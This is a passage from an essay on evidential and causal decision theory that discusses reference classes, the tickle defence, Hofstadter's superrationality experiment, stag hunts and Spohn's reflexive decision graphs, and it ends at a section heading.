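Measuring the variation isn't easy, though. Even if every class had the same true rate, the rates in samples of 200 people would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points through chance alone. That would rise to about 3.7 points if the true rates had a standard deviation of 1 point, and to about 4.1 if they had a standard deviation of 2 points. She would need samples from about 200 classes to tell these last two cases apart with any confidence.

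She would also have to decide which classes to measure. Cooperation rates probably vary very little between people born in different months, and much more between people with different views about decision theory. She would have to judge which of these comparisons is a better guide to people who have followed the argument, so she would face the reference class problem again, applied to classes instead of people. The problem is milder here, because she would only have to know whether the variation is above a low threshold.

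### Counting everyone who performed the act

The layered model starts with a given list of candidate classes and doesn't specify which people to include in them. Researchers who use EDT often leave this open too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests estimating EDT's probabilities by observing "similar agents facing the same decision problem". *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a mathematical treatment of cooperation among agents whose decisions are linked, sets aside the question of how anyone could tell that the decisions are linked.

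The crudest approach is to count everyone on record who performed the act. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 73% of them smoke, compared with 17% of everyone else. If 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of people without it do, then 52% of smokers will get cancer but only 8% of non-smokers. An agent who takes these figures as her own chances expects smoking to cost her about $434,000 and give her $1,000 worth of pleasure, so she abstains.

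A post on LessWrong argues that the mistake lies in her statistics, not in EDT. People who throw away expensive things are mostly rich, but nobody should expect to become rich, or to discover that she already is, by throwing away her watch. The people in the records threw things away because they could afford to, whereas she would be doing it because of an argument about decision theory. Treating herself as a random draw from the people who performed the act is therefore a form of *selection bias*, the error of generalizing from an unrepresentative sample.

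The post tentatively suggests a narrower class of sufficiently similar agents who performed the act in sufficiently similar circumstances, but leaves open exactly what the class should contain.

### Agents who decide in the same way

One way to make "similar" precise is to include only agents who use the same decision procedure. The same post shows that this can remove the correlation the procedure relied on.

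If everyone follows the crude version of EDT and nobody knows whether they have the lesion, everyone abstains, so smoking and the lesion can't be correlated. If the records do show a correlation, the smokers in them must have used some other procedure or known something about their own lesions, so they don't belong in the reference class.

Suppose the agents notice this and count only each other. A few have smoked by accident, for reasons unrelated to the lesion. In this class, smokers and non-smokers both have a 20.6% chance of cancer, so the agents see no added risk in smoking and all take it up. The lesion is then just as common among smokers as in the population at large, so nobody has a reason to stop. Abstaining made sense only while the agents compared themselves with people who decided differently.

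Something similar can happen to cooperation. Suppose a series of agents follow the argument for cooperating, and each sees the choices of everyone before her. The first has no earlier cases to go on, so she cooperates, and so do the next several hundred. But by about the thousandth agent, the dependence strength has fallen below the threshold, so she defects, even though she follows the same rule as everyone before her.

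Her choice is still some evidence about the others. The agents share a rule but apply it to different information, and another agent with a thousand predecessors would defect too. Whether she is in the same reference class as the first agent depends on how similar their circumstances have to be.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, showed that the choice of reference class can affect whether an agent loses money. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Conitzer constructed a variant in which a follower of EDT accepts a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. His argument requires her choice on one waking to be evidence about her choices on wakings where her information is different but "symmetric", not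 only on wakings where it is exactly the same.

### An objection from medicine

The selection-bias argument led to a long dispute in the comments. IlyaShpitser, a commenter with a background in causal inference, asked the argument's defenders to apply EDT to a problem that doctors actually face.

Doctors give a combination of HIV drugs mainly to patients who are already very sick. The drugs help, but patients who take them die more often than those who don't. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

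| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 405 of 900 die (45%) | 60 of 100 die (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 die (5%) | 90 of 900 die (10%) |
| All patients | 410 of 1,000 die (41%) | 150 of 1,000 die (15%) |

A doctor who compares the percentages in the bottom row will withhold a drug that saves lives. If the records show how ill each patient was, she can use the rows above instead. The commenter's version is harder because the records don't include this information.

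In that version, patients may receive the drugs at two stages. The first stage is randomized. The doctor then measures the patient's vital signs and uses them to decide whether to give the drugs at the second stage. The patient's underlying health, which nobody records, affects both the vital signs and the risk of death. Comparing patients with the same vital signs gives the wrong answer about the whole course of treatment, because the first dose helps partly by improving those signs.

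The correct method is called the g-formula. The doctor finds the death rate for each combination of doses and vital signs, then averages these rates, weighting them by how common each set of vital signs is among patients who had the given first dose. But she has to know the causal graph to see that this is the right average. The commenter argued that EDT is defined in terms of conditional probabilities alone, so it cannot identify the right average.

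One defender replied that a follower of EDT would condition on everything she had seen. At the second stage she knows the vital signs, and the doctors in the records based their choices only on those, so her own choice is no further evidence about the patient's hidden health. At the first stage, patients got the drugs at random, so she has nothing to correct for. Taking the decisions one at a time, she gets the right answer by ordinary conditioning.

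I think this reply works, but only if she knows how the doctors in the records made their choices.

 
That is causal knowledge, and the two sides disagreed about whether EDT may use it.

*Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, a follow-up post by one of the participants, argues that EDT may use causal reasoning. The records describe other patients, but EDT requires the doctor to have a probability for this one. It doesn't specify how she should estimate that probability, so she can use a causal model. Critics responded that if EDT can use any causal reasoning it needs, the difference between EDT and CDT becomes meaningless.

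Another commenter there put the objection in terms of reference classes. People usually know by intuition which correlations apply to them, but a robot doesn't. Suppose its model contains only fires and a fire alarm, and it prefers no fire. If it conditions on the alarm being silent, it will switch off the alarm to make a fire less likely. Treating the act as an intervention avoids this. It also gives a mechanical rule for picking the class, which is to use the graph with the arrows into the act removed.

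That rule works in the drug and alarm cases, but a follower of EDT can't adopt it everywhere. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it removes whatever connects her choice to the other player's, so the dependence strength is always zero and she always defects. She needs a way to discard the misleading correlation in the medical records while keeping the one between similar players. A commenter who still agreed with the original post's arguments said that its author eventually retracted them.

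### The tickle defence

The tickle defence narrows the reference class without interventions. It uses facts the agent knows about herself, starting with her desires.

Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. Of people with the lesion, 90% have the craving, compared with 10% of everyone else. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people with the craving smoke, and 10% of people without it do. These figures produce the smoking rates given earlier, but the correlation disappears once we separate people by craving:

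| Class | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 52% | 8% |
| People with the craving | 69% | 69% |
| People without the craving | 4% | 4% |

An agent who notices the craving should compare herself only with other people who have it, and in that class smoking brings pleasure with no downside.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed accepts this defence for realistic medical cases. The defence assumes that the lesion affects her choice only through her present beliefs and desires, and that she knows those well enough that her choice tells her nothing new about them. A lesion that changed how she reasons rather than what she wants would violate the first assumption.

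With these payoffs, even a weak correlation remaining within the reference class is enough to stop her smoking. Suppose that 81% of people with both the craving and the lesion smoke, instead of 80%. Among people with the craving, smoking then raises the chance of cancer by about 1.3 percentage points. Avoiding that increase is worth about $13,400 to her, so she abstains. A weak resemblance is enough for cooperation for the same reason, because the prize is so large.

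Ellery Eells generalised the defence so that it doesn't depend on a noticeable craving. A common cause might work through a mixture of beliefs and desires that produces no particular feeling. But if the agent is rational, her choice follows from her beliefs and desires, so someone who knew all of them would learn nothing about the cause from her choice. In effect, Eells narrows the reference class to people with exactly her beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) points out that this assumes she has access to a proposition that completely describes her beliefs and desires, which is a demanding assumption.

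In a later version, the *metatickle* defence, the agent works out which option looks better, notices that she is leaning towards it, treats the leaning as evidence and calculates again. The reference class keeps narrowing, from people with her desires to people with her desires who are leaning the same way. Once she is nearly certain what she will do, doing it gives her little new evidence. In Newcomb's problem this leads her to take both boxes, unless we stipulate, as Neal does, that not even an initial leaning changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

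Philosophers disagree about whether deliberation works like this. Some have used mathematical models to argue that the tickle defence fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the defence succeeds in models that represent rational deliberation properly, though he describes his proposal as modest.

*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) separates the lesion case from Newcomb's problem in another way. A gene that influences a choice resembles a predictor who makes her forecast come true by interfering with the agent's decision, whereas Newcomb's predictor only forecasts the decision. On this account, EDT and CDT, once properly qualified, disagree only when the predictor doesn't interfere.

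### Ahmed's reply

Ahmed's reply about Alice and Sue limits how far the tickle defence applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two players may have the same desires and also deliberate in the same way.

Suppose the way of deliberating that Alice and Sue share leads to cooperation either 70% or 30% of the time, and Alice considers the two rates equally likely. Narrowing the class to people with her desires doesn't reduce her uncertainty about the rate, and the dependence strength is 0.16.

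Alice would still cooperate if the similarity were much weaker. If the possible rates were 52% and 48%, the dependence strength would be 0.0016, which is still above the threshold. The tickle defence would lead Alice to defect only if her self-knowledge removed nearly all of her uncertainty about how people like her decide. The metatickle defence is meant to establish this by letting her observe her own deliberation as it proceeds. Ahmed's reply depends on her still having something to learn when she finishes deliberating.

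### Everyone who reasons correctly

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already considered the extreme case of this kind of similarity. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he asked what a player should do if everyone in the game reasons correctly.

Hofstadter compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to long division. Two schoolchildren who have had no contact with each other will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Similarly, if the Prisoner's Dilemma has a correct answer, all rational players will find it, so they will all cooperate or all defect. Each player does better if they all cooperate, so cooperation must be the correct answer. Hofstadter called players who reason like this *superrational*. They must be rational, rely on each other's rationality, rely on each other's reliance on it, and so on.

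Superrational players who follow the same procedure can still act differently if the procedure is random. Hofstadter imagined offering twenty people a billion-dollar prize, which one of them wins only if nobody else claims it. If all twenty claim it, or none do, they get nothing. His solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send in a claim only if one particular number comes up. Exactly one person then claims the prize about 38% of the time.

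Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality and relied on examples like these. The main gap is the step from "all rational players choose alike" to "so they cooperate". A follower of CDT can accept the first claim and reply that rational players all defect, because defecting is better whatever the others do. She would then regard a world of rational cooperators as impossible, even if it might be a better one. Hofstadter's class contains everyone who reasons correctly, so nobody can say who belongs to it without first settling whether correct reasoning leads to cooperation or defection.

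### Hofstadter's trial with twenty friends

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each sent him a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which counted as a move against all nineteen others. In each pair, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1. If they chose differently, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. He asked them to maximize their own winnings and to consult no one, and told them they were all about equally bright. Everyone would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected.

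Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each defector received $5 for each of the six cooperators and $1 for each of the other thirteen defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator received $3 for each of the other five cooperators, or $15. Both totals match Hofstadter's. The defectors did much better than the cooperators, but worse than they would have done if everyone had cooperated.

The cooperators don't provide much support for superrationality either. One tossed a coin, another said he would rather be cheated than cheat, and a third didn't want a magazine to list him as a defector. Hofstadter complained that the early cooperators had done it "for the wrong reasons". The defectors included Robert Axelrod, well known for his work on cooperation in repeated games, so intelligence and expertise evidently weren't enough to put someone in the reference class.

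Scott Buresh's reasoning came closest to the calculations in this report. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and accurately predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that he would make about three times as much by defecting, and defected. Three times is roughly right for comparing a defector with a cooperator in the same group ($43 and $15). But with six of the others cooperating, he would get $43 by defecting and $18 by cooperating, or about 2.4 times as much.

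Hofstadter criticized Buresh for using himself as evidence about the others and then deciding as if his final choice were no evidence at all. But a follower of EDT might well have defected too. With these payoffs, she should cooperate only if she thinks each of the others is more than about 71% likely to match her choice, whichever it is. In the million-dollar version, the threshold is only 50.05%. Even if she started with no data and treated every rate of cooperation in the class as equally likely, she would expect $38 from cooperating and about $44 from defecting.

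Treating one's own inclinations as evidence about others can also undermine cooperation. The mathematician Bob Wolf suggested a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to do the same. Someone who feels a slight temptation to press may infer that the others feel it too, which gives her a better reason to press. The others can all make the same inference. Hofstadter called this *reverberant doubt*.

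### Choosing for part of the group

A more practical version of Hofstadter's idea requires only some players to reason alike. In the comments on gwern's 2012 post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a user called orthonormal proposed estimating how many players are thinking in this reflexive way. An agent then treats its own choice as the choice of everyone in that group, and treats everyone else's choices as fixed.

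In Hofstadter's game, if the block contains b of the other nineteen players and c players outside it cooperate, cooperating earns 3 × (b + c) dollars and defecting earns 19 + 4c. Cooperating therefore earns more only if the block contains at least seven of the others when no outsiders cooperate, or at least nine when six outsiders do. Judging from the reasons Hofstadter reported, hardly any of his friends were thinking this way, and orthonormal concluded that defecting was the correct choice at the time. Orthonormal might have cooperated in a game with experienced LessWrong users, who had discussed such arguments for years.

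Decision theory researcher Caspar Oesterheld argued the opposite. Someone who comes up with the idea alone, and has never seen how anyone else responds to it, has only her own choice as data, so that choice is strong evidence about the others. She would learn much less from it if she had read surveys of what philosophers and forum users do in these problems. Likewise, in the three-class example, the class with no recorded cases gave the highest dependence strength.

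Oesterheld is right about the direction of the effect, but in Hofstadter's game a lack of data isn't enough to justify cooperating. An agent with a symmetric Beta(a, a) prior should cooperate only if a is below 2/3. Such a prior puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, so she must think it likely that almost everyone will cooperate or that almost no one will. She could reasonably believe this if she thought some common factor would push nearly all the players the same way.

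## Adding the shared factor to the causal graph

A factor that influences many players in the same direction is a common cause of their choices, so a causal graph of the game needs a node for it. Adding the node changes what a player should expect the others to do. Whether it should also change her own choice depends on her decision theory and the game.

### A graph without the shared factor

Neal's two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, can serve as the players again. The simplest graph has a node for each choice and one for what Alice receives:

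Alice's choice → Alice's payoff ← Sue's choice

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) leaves out the payoff node because the two choices already determine the payoff, but including it makes the graph easier to read.

The graph correctly has no arrow between the choices, since the women can't communicate. But it also gives the choices no common cause, which makes them independent. If Alice initially thinks Sue is 50% likely to cooperate, her own choice gives her no reason to change that estimate. Past cases don't either, even if we add 10,000 earlier players to the graph in the same way and Alice sees every one of them cooperate.

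Altair uses a story about two calculators to show what is wrong with such a graph. Mayan engineers build a device from cords and pegs, and Chinese scholars of the Song dynasty build an automatic abacus. The two civilizations have had no contact for thousands of years, but both devices happen to be multiplying 758,439 by 990,452. Someone who hasn't worked out the answer might think its third digit is as likely to be odd as even. If she then sees an odd third digit on the Chinese device, she should expect one on the Mayan device too. If she modelled the devices as two unconnected nodes, she would still put the probability at 50%.

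### Adding the class rate

The next graph adds a node for the class rate, with an arrow to each choice:

Alice's choice ← class rate → Sue's choice

Both choices still have arrows to the payoff. The new part has the same shape as the barometer graph, with the class rate in place of air pressure. Altair's graph of the Prisoner's Dilemma has a node called "Common causes" in this position. These causes could be influences such as a decision theory course that both players took or a briefing before the game. The class-rate node represents all such influences with one number, q, the probability that a member of the class cooperates.

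This shorthand can mislead, because a proportion doesn't cause anyone's choice. Here q stands for influences that were in place before Alice or Sue chose, so the arrows point away from it. If q were just the proportion of embezzlers who end up cooperating, Alice's and Sue's choices would help determine it, and the arrows would have to point towards it.

To check the graph, suppose Alice's belief about q is Beta(1, 1), so she treats every rate as equally likely. The chance that both women cooperate is then the average of q², which is 1/3.

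| | No shared node | Class rate unknown | Class rate known to be 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 25% | 33.3% | 49% |
| Only Alice cooperates | 25% | 16.7% | 21% |
| Only Sue cooperates | 25% | 16.7% | 21% |
| Both defect | 25% | 33.3% | 9% |
| Sue cooperates, given that Alice does | 50% | 66.7% | 70% |
| Sue cooperates, given that Alice defects | 50% | 33.3% | 70% |

The middle column reproduces the dependence strength of 1/3 from the Beta formula. In the last column the dependence disappears because Alice knows the rate. This is an instance of the *causal Markov condition*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a requirement on causal models. Under this condition, once someone knows all the direct causes of an event, only the event itself and its effects can give her more information about it.

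Alice might doubt that embezzlers have anything as definite as a class rate. A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931 partly addresses this doubt. A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering it makes no difference to its probability. For example, Alice might think that "Sue cooperates and Mary defects" is exactly as likely as "Sue defects and Mary cooperates". *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that if an exchangeable sequence could go on indefinitely, its data have the same probabilities as data from a process that first fixes an unknown rate and then draws each case independently at that rate. So if Alice sees the members of a large class as interchangeable, the class-rate graph matches her beliefs about what they will do. The theorem is only about probabilities, though, and doesn't show that the graph's arrows are causal.

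Psychological twins are not interchangeable with everyone else, so the graph needs another node for them. Arrows can run from the class rate to a rate for the pair, and from the pair's rate to each twin's choice. For perfect twins, the pair's rate is either 0 or 1, and Alice may not know which even if she knows the class rate.

### Why causal decision theory still recommends defecting

A follower of CDT treats her act as an intervention, so she removes the arrow from the class rate to her own choice. Guo and colleagues work out what this means for exchangeable data. Intervening on one case replaces its probability with certainty and leaves every other case's link to the rate alone. They prove that this doesn't change the probabilities for the other cases. If Alice's belief about the rate is Beta(a, b), Sue therefore cooperates with probability a ÷ (a + b), whichever act Alice is considering.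 Alice's options are worth:

- cooperating: a ÷ (a + b) × $1,000,000
- defecting: a ÷ (a + b) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, cooperating is worth $500,000 under CDT and defecting is worth $501,000. Under EDT, with the same graph and prior, cooperating is worth $666,667 and defecting $334,333. Adding the common cause lets Alice represent the dependence correctly, but gives her no reason to cooperate under CDT.

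Altair reaches the same verdict for any payoffs that form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and counts it as a failure of CDT because two players who follow CDT do worse than two who cooperate. But CDT has a practical advantage in this game because it doesn't need probabilities for the possible common causes. Altair notes that EDT can't recommend anything without them.

An example in Stern (2016), *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, helps explain why one might remove an arrow that Alice believes is really there. Pete Carroll, an American football coach, is watching a recording of a Super Bowl that his team narrowly lost after he called a passing play. He could ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a running play instead. But if he wants to make better calls in future, he should ask what a running play would have led to from the same position.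 Removing the arrows into his choice restricts him to the second question. Stern says causal decision theorists are convinced that a correlation between an agent's act and something she can't cause should be irrelevant to her choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock holds that an agent should *pretend* that her act is free of causal influence.

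Alice only has to pretend the arrow is missing while she is deciding. Once she has defected, she can put it back and lower her estimate that Sue cooperates from 1/2 to 1/3. But if a real intervention, such as a software fault, sent Alice's payment to Sue whatever Alice decided, the payment would be no evidence about embezzlers, and her estimate for Sue would stay at 1/2. If she then saw Mary freely choose to cooperate, her estimate for Sue would rise to 2/3.

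In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow tries to explain why people feel that the evidence should count anyway. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which have identical contents. Each box holds $100 if a predictor forecast that she would take Lefty, and $10 if the forecast was Righty. She is certain that the forecast is accurate. A follower of EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so she would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A friend who could see into the boxes would think she was wasting the money, because the other box holds the same amount.

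Gallow argues that the agent controls what she believes about the boxes and mistakes this for control over what is in them. Likewise, a friend who knew the class rate would see Alice give up $1,000 by cooperating, whether the rate was 10% or 90%. Gallow's diagnosis explains the intuition well if CDT is right, but it won't persuade someone who follows EDT, and Gallow expects only causal decision theorists to accept the lesson. Ahmed's earlier reply, that learning the hidden fact changes the agent's problem, applies here too.

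### A game where the class rate matters to causal decision theory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower of CDT doesn't need to know how likely Sue is to cooperate. In many other games, the follower's choice depends on what the other player will probably do, so the class rate can affect it.

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters decide separately what to hunt. If both hunt stag, each gets 10. Someone who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and someone who hunts hare gets 4 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is therefore better if the other hunter is more than 40% likely to do the same.

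Suppose a hunter's belief about the rate of stag hunting among people like her is Beta(3.5, 6.5). The average rate is 35%, so hunting stag is worth 3.5 and she should hunt hare. But suppose she notices, before working any of this out, that she is inclined to hunt stag. If she is typical, she can treat the inclination as one more case from the class, in the same way that Alice could treat her choice as one. This is the effect on her estimates:

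| What she takes into account | Chance that the other hunts stag | Value of stag | Value of hare | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases only | 35% | 3.5 | 4 | Hare |
| Also an inclination to stag | 40.9% | 4.09 | 4 | Stag |
| Also an inclination to hare | 31.8% | 3.18 | 4 | Hare |

Either inclination gives her a reason to act on it, although neither influences the other hunter. She is still following CDT, because she learns something about herself, and therefore about people like her, before she evaluates the act, and she doesn't treat the act itself as evidence.

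The graph without a shared node would not show this, because her inclination would be no evidence about anyone else. But the effect is small unless she knows little about the class. If her belief is as strong as one based on ten past cases, as it is here, both inclinations support themselves only if the average rate is between 34% and 44%. If it is as strong as one based on a hundred cases, the range is 39.4% to 40.4%.

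### Deliberational causal decision theory

Treating an inclination as a complete extra case assumes that the agent is certain to act on it. Deliberational versions of CDT, associated with Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, allow for the stages before she is certain. In these versions, her leanings are the probabilities she gives to her own acts. As in the metatickle defence, she treats her leanings as new evidence and compares the acts again, but she ranks them by CDT.

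Let p be the hunter's current probability that she will hunt stag. Her probability that the other hunter will do so is (3.5 + p) ÷ 11, so hunting stag is worth 10 × (3.5 + p) ÷ 11. This is more than 4 only if p is above 0.9. If p is lower, hare looks better, so she leans towards hare, which makes stag look worse still. If she is already more than 90% sure that she will hunt stag, the same process leads her to stag. If she starts by assuming that she is typical, p is 0.35 and she ends up hunting hare.

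Leaning towards an option can also make it look worse. In Death in Damascus, a problem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man will be in either Damascus or Aleppo at midnight and will escape Death if they are in different cities. Death is good at predicting where he will be, so leaning towards Aleppo gives him evidence that Death will be there, which makes Damascus look better. The reverse happens if he leans towards Damascus. Two similar commuters who both want the emptier of two roads face the same problem, and a class rate can replace Death's forecast in their case.

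Arntzenius and Joyce argue that in some such problems rational deliberation settles on probabilities for the options instead of on one option. Arntzenius thinks that if the agent regrets the option she ends up with, her regret counts against the option's rationality, but Joyce disagrees. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object to both of them that deliberation should end with an option.

The difficulty in the stag hunt is that she has two stable options. Stag and hare are both *self-ratifying*, meaning that each is the best option given that the agent takes it. The encyclopedia calls how to choose among several self-ratifying options an open problem. One proposal, from Gallow and David Barnett, is to compare how much better each option is than its rival, given that the agent takes it. Stag beats hare by 4.09 − 4 = 0.09, and hare beats stag by 4 − 3.18 = 0.82, so by this rule she should hunt hare.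 Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids the option with the best prospects. Here, two such hunters following it would get 4 each when they could have had 10 each.

Deliberation of this kind can't lead Alice to cooperate. If p is now her probability that she will cooperate, Sue's chance of cooperating is (a + p) ÷ (a + b + 1), and defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating for every value of p. With Beta(1, 1), Alice expects $501,000 from defecting when she is undecided. As she becomes sure that she will defect, this falls to $334,333, which is what a follower of EDT expects from defecting. She still has no reason to change her mind, because her estimate already accounts for what her defecting implies about Sue and cooperating would still earn her $1,000 less.

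### Treating the agent as setting the class rate

The dependence has no effect in CDT because the intervention removes the arrow into Alice's choice. One could instead intervene on the class rate and leave both arrows below it in place. If Alice could set the rate at 1 by cooperating and at 0 by defecting, then cooperating would be worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so cooperating would be the right choice under CDT.

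This wrongly treats one embezzler as deciding what all embezzlers do. Suppose Alice has seen 10,000 past cases. Her choice can move her estimate of the rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the proposal lets it move the rate itself from 0 to 1. In the earlier referendum example, a win was worth $10,000 to the voter, and her vote was worth about $80 under EDT and 80 cents under CDT. If she could set the class rate, her vote would be worth the full $10,000, because it would determine everyone else's vote too.

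Every other member of the class would have the same claim to set the rate. If Alice cooperates and Sue defects, Alice has set it at 1 and Sue has set it at 0. *postCDT*, a blog post on decision theory, makes the general point that pretending to decide for a node above one's own action doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma unless both players are deciding for exactly the same node.

A more modest version would let Alice's act change the rate only as much as it changes her estimate of the rate. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, Alice's cooperating would make Sue 2/3 likely to cooperate, and her defecting would make Sue 1/3 likely to. EDT gives the same figures, and the only difference is that this version calls the evidence an effect. The suggestion is more plausible for nodes that are more closely tied to the agent, such as her own standing disposition or a procedure that both players carry out.

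### Mistakes in drawing the graph

The most obvious mistake is to leave a common cause out of the graph. A CDT follower defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma with or without that node, but omitting it can change her choice in a stag hunt. Omitting it also removes an EDT follower's reason to cooperate.

A causal graph can include a common cause and still fail to show that two answers are correlated. Altair first tries adding a node to the calculator graph for any physical connection between the two devices, with arrows to the state of each device and from there to its answer. But if someone inspects both devices and finds that they multiply correctly, the devices' states screen off the connection. The answers are then independent in the graph, even though the inspector knows they will match and doesn't yet know what they are. Altair therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication itself.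 Similarly, Alice could know everything about the background she shares with Sue and still not have worked out which choice it leads to.

Another mistake is to draw an arrow from Alice's choice to Sue's. CDT would then recommend cooperating, because Alice's cooperation would make Sue more likely to cooperate. The arrow would be correct if Sue were watching Alice and tended to copy her, but in the story neither knows what the other has done. The two women are also in identical positions, so any reason for this arrow would equally justify one from Sue's choice to Alice's, and the two arrows would form a loop.

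The mistake doesn't show up in the probabilities alone. Suppose a Pólya urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and whoever draws a ball puts it back along with another of the same colour. After a white draw, the next is white with probability 2/3. A Beta(1, 1) prior gives the same probability that Sue cooperates after Alice does, and the two models also agree on longer sequences. Guo and colleagues show that a more elaborate urn also has the same probabilities as a process with fixed, unknown rates. But each draw from the urn affects the next one. Adding a white ball would make white more likely, whereas forcing Alice to cooperate would not affect Sue. To choose between the two graphs, Alice has to know how the choices come about, which she can't learn from any record of past choices.

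The class can also depend on the act. Alice might reason that if she cooperates, she belongs to the class of cooperators, whose cooperation rate is 100%, and if she defects, she belongs to the class of defectors, whose rate is 0%. Both rates hold by definition, but neither gives her reason to think Sue is in the same class. Her choice also determines her class, so her membership can't be a common cause of her choice and Sue's.

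A less obvious version describes the other player in terms of Alice's own act. Suppose Alice divides the possibilities into "Sue matches me" and "Sue doesn't match me", and gives the first a fixed probability of 90%. Cooperating then comes out at $900,000 and defecting at $101,000, apparently without any appeal to evidence. But whether Sue matches Alice depends partly on what Alice does. If Sue is 50% likely to cooperate, and Alice can't influence her, then Sue is 50% likely to match either choice. Whatever Sue's probability of cooperating, the chances of a match if Alice cooperates and if she defects must add up to 100%, so they can't both be 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly divides Newcomb's problem into a right and a wrong prediction, and shows that CDT still recommends taking both boxes if the agent works out the probabilities properly.

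*postCDT* proposes deliberately adding a node with arrows *from* both choices, whose value is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ, and holding it at 1. Removing the arrows into Alice's choice leaves the connection between the choices intact, so she should cooperate with a twin. The post suggests that the method might also favour smoking in the lesion problem, which would give a follower of CDT the answer many people want in both cases. But it doesn't explain why a common effect should be fixed in advance, and its author calls the result an ugly fix and suspects it is mostly an odd modification of EDT. A later note on the post concedes that the proposal doesn't work as written unless the agent's decision is deterministic.

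## Treating the agent as choosing a policy or intention

Alice can't set the rate at which embezzlers in general cooperate, but she may have more control over her own plans. If an agent made up her mind before anyone predicted her choice, her plan could have influenced both her act and the prediction. A *policy node* represents a plan or standing disposition of this kind, and comes before the act and before any prediction of it. In Newcomb's problem, the graph is

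act ← policy → prediction

with further arrows from the act and the prediction to the payoff.

If the agent intervenes on her act, she removes the arrow from her policy to her act, and the prediction stays as it was. If she intervenes on her policy, the arrows from it to the act and the prediction remain, so both change together. With a predictor who reads policies correctly 90% of the time, a policy of one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and a policy of two-boxing has an expected value of $101,000. EDT gives the same figures, but this calculation uses only the causal effects of the policy.

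### The toxin puzzle

Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) used a graph like this to argue that followers of CDT should take one box. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to find it "self-pitying" to complain that the predictor rewards irrational people.

His argument is easier to follow in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and the reward depends only on what it detects. By noon she will have no reason to drink, because the scan will be over. She knows this now, so it seems she can't form the intention.

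In Spohn's answer, what the agent should do depends on when she decides. If she leaves the decision until noon, she won't drink and won't get the money. But if she decides before midnight, her decision affects both the scan and what she does the next day. She would rather have $10,000 and a few hours of sickness than neither, so she should decide to drink. Her decision has to include an intention not to reconsider, since otherwise the scanner would detect that she hadn't really decided.

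### Decision graphs and reflexive decision graphs

Spohn calls a causal graph drawn from the agent's point of view a *decision graph*. It has *action nodes*, which the agent sets directly, and *occurrence nodes* for everything else. Action nodes have no arrows into them, because the agent is choosing these acts instead of predicting them. The usual decision graph for Newcomb's problem is

act → payoff ← prediction

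and a follower of CDT who uses it takes both boxes.

A *reflexive decision graph* adds *decision nodes*. The value of a decision node is a decision situation, meaning the agent's beliefs and desires together with the intention they lead to. Each action node has exactly one incoming arrow, from a decision node. One decision node can govern several acts and can come long before them, as when someone plans a holiday months ahead.

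A decision node can also have effects besides the agent's acts. Spohn says his whole argument depends on this possibility, which he considers ordinary. People's faces and gestures often reveal what they intend before they act.

Ellery Eells had already drawn a graph of this kind and reached the opposite conclusion. He supposed that some unknown common cause influenced the agent's decision situation and the prediction separately:

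act ← decision ← common cause → prediction

As in the tickle defence, the agent's self-knowledge screens off her act from the common cause, so she takes both boxes. Spohn removes the unknown cause and lets the decision situation itself influence the prediction:

act ← decision → prediction

With this graph, he thinks, a follower of CDT should clearly decide to take one box.

This reasoning doesn't make Spohn's agent give up smoking in the lesion problem, because neither her desire to smoke nor her decision affects whether she gets cancer. Spohn then changes the story so that the desire causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. He thinks a rational agent in this case would neither want to smoke nor smoke. This is good advice for someone who can prevent the desire, but someone who already has it gains nothing by abstaining.

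### Reducing the graph

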